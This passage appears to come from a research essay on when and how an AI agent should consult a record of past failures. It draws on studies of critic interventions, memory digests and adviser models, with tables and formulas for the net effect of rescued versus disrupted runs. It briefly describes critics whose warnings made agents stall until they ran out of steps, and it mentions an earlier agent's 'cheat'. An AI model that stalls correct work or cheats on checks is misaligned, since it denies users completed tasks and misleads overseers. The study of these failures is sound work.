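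The reasoner also has to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that a reasoner without that certainty can rationally refuse free and relevant information. Developers have good reason to doubt that agents update correctly. Mishra and Mishra tested agents on facts that had changed between sessions. In the 55 cases where a search had placed the latest value in the agents' input, they acted on it in only 30. The automatic count missed some uses, so the true figure is probably a little higher. In the example, suppose that reading leads the agent to refuse every task with probability m, and that it otherwise reasons perfectly. Reading is then worth (1 − m) × 5.33, which is more than 4 only if m is below 25%.

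Good's theorem also applies only to a reasoner deciding whether it should learn more itself. Neth points out that the theorem doesn't carry over to deciding whether someone else should learn more, which is what a developer decides when giving an agent a memory. The developer has to compare the agent's runs with and without the memory.

### Rescued runs and disrupted runs

That comparison needs to count both the failing runs a change rescues and the successful runs it disrupts. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, did this for warnings given mid-task. They trained a small critic model to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail, and the critic reached an AUROC of 0.94 on unseen tasks. When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning,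 up to three times per task.

The researchers tried both kinds of intervention, each with and without a statistical correction to the critic's probabilities. The table gives the best of these four versions for each agent. HotPotQA questions each require several facts, and ALFWorld tasks are household tasks in a text-based game.

| Tasks | Agent's model | Success without critic | Success with critic | Change in points |
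|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

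The critic helped only on the household tasks, where agents nearly always failed without it, even though picking the best version afterwards biases the results in its favor. The gain of 2.8 points is statistically significant (p = 0.014), but its size is uncertain because it is smaller than the 4 points the test could reliably detect.

A short derivation explains why success rates matter so much. Let s be the agent's success rate without the intervention, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it disrupts. The success rate changes by

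(1 − s) × r − s × d,

which is positive only when

s < r / (r + d).

An agent that succeeds half the time benefits from consulting the record if r, the share of failing runs that consulting rescues, is larger than d, the share of successful runs that it disrupts. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, r has to be more than nine times d, because there are nine successful runs that could be disrupted for every failing run that could be rescued.

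Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of about 50 tasks before switching an intervention on. In their pilot on household tasks, Qwen-3-8B succeeded 10.7% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. The intervention should help if the success rate is below 0.12 / 0.68, or 18%, as it was here. The full test on 202 tasks confirmed the prediction.

A pilot this small can prevent a disaster, but its estimates are rough. At a success rate of 10.7%, one pass through 50 tasks yields about five successes from which to estimate d. Some outcomes also change by chance between runs. Developers can measure this by rerunning the agent without the intervention, as Lee and colleagues did. The published success rates are safer evidence than the counts of rescues and disruptions. For GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA, Vasudev and colleagues list 58 rescues and 13 disruptions,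 which would be a clear net gain, but the model's success rates there stayed level or fell.

In every disrupted HotPotQA run, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first step or two. One agent, asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, knew it was Laurie Metcalf. The critic objected, the agent began to search, the critic objected to the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax-M2.1, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

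Even a critic that knew exactly which runs would fail, and intervened only in those, would have raised success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 points. Running every question twice and always keeping the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. A company could similarly run a database conversion twice on copies and keep the better result.

These warnings were generic and came in the middle of a task. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) tests reading a record in advance more directly. Before each of 99 bug-fixing tasks, its system gave a coding agent a digest of about 270 tokens (a few paragraphs) on a similar bug that an agent had already fixed. Over three runs of each task, 20 attempts that had failed without the digest succeeded with it, and 12 that had succeeded without it failed with it. The success rate rose from 24.9% to 27.6%, which could be chance (p = 0.22), and the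 cost per task fell by 17%.

Here r is 20 out of 223 failing runs, or 9%, and d is 12 out of 74 successful ones, or 16%. By the same formula, the digests should help only an agent that solves fewer than about 36% of the tasks without them. That figure is rough, since r and d may differ for other agents. It does fit the results the researchers got when they changed the model, as the same memory helped agents of middling ability and hurt the strongest ones. However, the digests described solved problems, so nobody knows whether digests of failures would have the same effect.

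### What should the agent do about a likely failure?

A forecast of failure doesn't show which response would help. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) distinguish three causes of failure. If a task is too hard for any model, the agent should stop or ask a person. If the model is too weak, a stronger one should take over. Trying again is worthwhile only if this particular attempt went badly.

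On 500 software problems, the better of two representative programs for predicting failure from a coding agent's steps so far had an AUROC of 0.63. A score that ignored the attempt and counted how many of 16 other models had failed the same problem reached 0.92. This is good evidence for keeping counts of outcomes and sharing them between agents. But a new task has no such count, and counts from similar tasks will predict failure less well.

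Retrying can work because luck plays a large part in the outcome. In repeated runs by two older models, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between attempts by the same model at the same problem. A record could help an agent decide whether to retry if it kept every outcome with the model's name. Mixed results on one kind of task would be a reason to try again, while failures by every model would be a reason to ask a person.

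Intervening selectively can help even an agent that usually succeeds. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's information outdated or incomplete during household tasks, then continued from the same point with and without a fresh look at its surroundings. They used these pairs to train a system that predicts the chance of success with and without the fresh look, and takes it only when the benefit seems large enough. The success rate rose from 70.3% to 73.3%, or nine more runs out of 300, and the system never intervened in runs where the agent's information was correct. The researchers planted the errors, and natural ones may be harder to recognise.

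Rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared about 720,000 trajectories in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* and found that a change that improves one agent can break another. They also found that recovery mainly repairs failures that leave a visible error. In the migration example, a timeout is visible but the garbled names produced no error, so a check before the switch would matter far more than a recovery procedure during it.

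### Before or after drafting the plan

An agent can read its record before it plans, or draft a plan and then look for past failures of the same steps. *SemaClaw* (2026) argues for loading memory before the first reasoning step, so that the agent knows about a constraint before it can violate it. Reading early may also limit the planning fallacy, because the agent has no plan of its own yet.

The drawback of searching before planning is that the system can search only for the task's description, and "move the customer database" resembles every migration on file. Once the agent has planned to convert each table in one go, the system can search for that step and find the two lock failures.

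A system can consult its record both before and after drafting a plan. In *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026), the agent first receives a general workflow for the task. It then divides the task into as many as six parts, and the system finds a past example for each part before work begins. ReasoningBank's gains came from reading lessons before the first action, and PreFlect's came from checking a drafted plan, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to compare fairly. No published experiment appears to have given one agent the same record at both times.

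### Base rate first, causes second

Starting with the count gives the agent a number that it needs evidence to change. Six of the ten earlier migrations succeeded, so the estimate starts at 0.60, below the threshold of 0.75. Two of the ten failed because of locks. If converting in batches prevents a share f of such failures, and those migrations then succeed, the estimate becomes

0.60 + 0.20 × f.

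This exceeds 0.75 only if f is above 0.75. The agent can therefore start if it has evidence, perhaps from trials on a copy, that batches prevent more than three quarters of lock failures. An agent that begins with its own forecast of 0.95 does not need this evidence.

The Critic Experience Bank gives some indirect support for using both kinds of information, since random past cases reduced its overconfidence and similar ones improved its ranking more. But neither that experiment nor any other published test of agents in this literature varied the order. Order alone may not offset the influence of a vivid log, so another precaution is to limit how much of the log the agent sees. *Memory as Belief* (2026) uses a separate prompt to turn failure memories into at most two short warnings for the model that does the task.

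### The planner, a critic or a person

Letting the planner read the record takes the fewest resources, since it needs no other model or person. But the planner has the most opportunity to explain the failures away, and anything it reads can influence its later work. A separate critic could read the full logs and pass on only a warning, so the planner would not see the code of an old cheat.

Critics also have drawbacks. PreFlect's critic rejected about three quarters of the plans it saw, and the system cost 18% more to run. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tested an outside adviser for an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and worked on tasks by typing commands. The adviser, a small decision model called Jev, gave advice when the agent seemed stuck, after every ten steps, and when it tried to finish. The agent passed 73.0% of attempts with and without Jev, but Jev raised the cost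 by 19%. With random advice at the same moments, the agent passed 71.4% of attempts at no extra cost. The test had only 21 tasks, so it could have missed a benefit of several percentage points.

Jev ranked the agent's requests to finish fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78, but its probabilities were too low. On average it gave the work a 50% chance of being complete, when 87% of those runs passed, so it kept prompting the agent to check work that was already correct. A simple count of past outcomes would have revealed this error. It would also have shown that there was little to gain, because even the runs that Jev rated as doubtful passed 79% of the time. No adviser ever told the agent to give up, although most of the unadvised agent's failures ended at a time or spending limit.

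Whether a person should read the record depends mostly on the stakes. In the earlier example, reading was worth 1.33 when success gained 10. If a successful migration is worth $10,000 and a failed one costs $30,000, reading the record is worth about $1,330, well above the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. If those amounts are $10 and $30, it is worth only $1.33, and only an automatic reader makes sense. A person may also know things that the agent doesn't, such as that several thousand invoices go out the next morning. But people can ignore a base rate too, as Kahneman's committee did. No published experiment appears to have given the same agent's record to a planner, a critic and a person and compared their decisions.

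### Every time, or only before irreversible steps?

Reading the record is most worthwhile when failure causes a large loss. If a failed task loses 2 instead of 30, the threshold for starting falls to 2/12 (0.17), and the agent should start whether its estimate of success is 0.95 or 0.65. Reading could then help only by improving the plan. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that using a strong language model to choose memories is slow and expensive, so it suits infrequent, high-stakes queries.

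An agent that waits until the irreversible step to read the record can't recover the hours it has already spent on the conversion, though, and reading only at the start isn't enough either. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of situations in which agents should not act, contains 263 pairs of tasks, and in 37% of them the reason to hold back emerges only after the agent starts using its tools.

Some systems wait for signs of trouble before retrieving more from the record. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) searches its memory again when an agent keeps repeating itself. REM shows the agent the detailed edits from an earlier fix only after the agent's own work fails a check, and removes them after one use. Adding these edits to the short digest raised the success rate only from 26.9% to 27.6%, a difference of two runs in 297. Such triggers also come too late for a live database, because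 the first sign of trouble may be the damage itself.

For the migration, a reasonable arrangement would put a little of the record in front of the agent early and save the expensive reading for the switch:

| When | What to read | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Before planning | Counts of past successes and failures | The planner |
| After drafting a plan, before the conversion | Causes of failure that match the planned steps | A critic, which passes on one or two warnings |
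| Before switching the website over | Full logs of similar failures, and the results of a trial on a copy | A person |

Nobody has tested this arrangement as a whole. A fair test would randomly vary who reads the record and when, and count failures that become successes separately from successes that become failures. It would also need two control groups. One would repeat the tasks without a record, to measure how often results change by chance. The other would receive irrelevant entries of the same length, to check whether the record's content matters.
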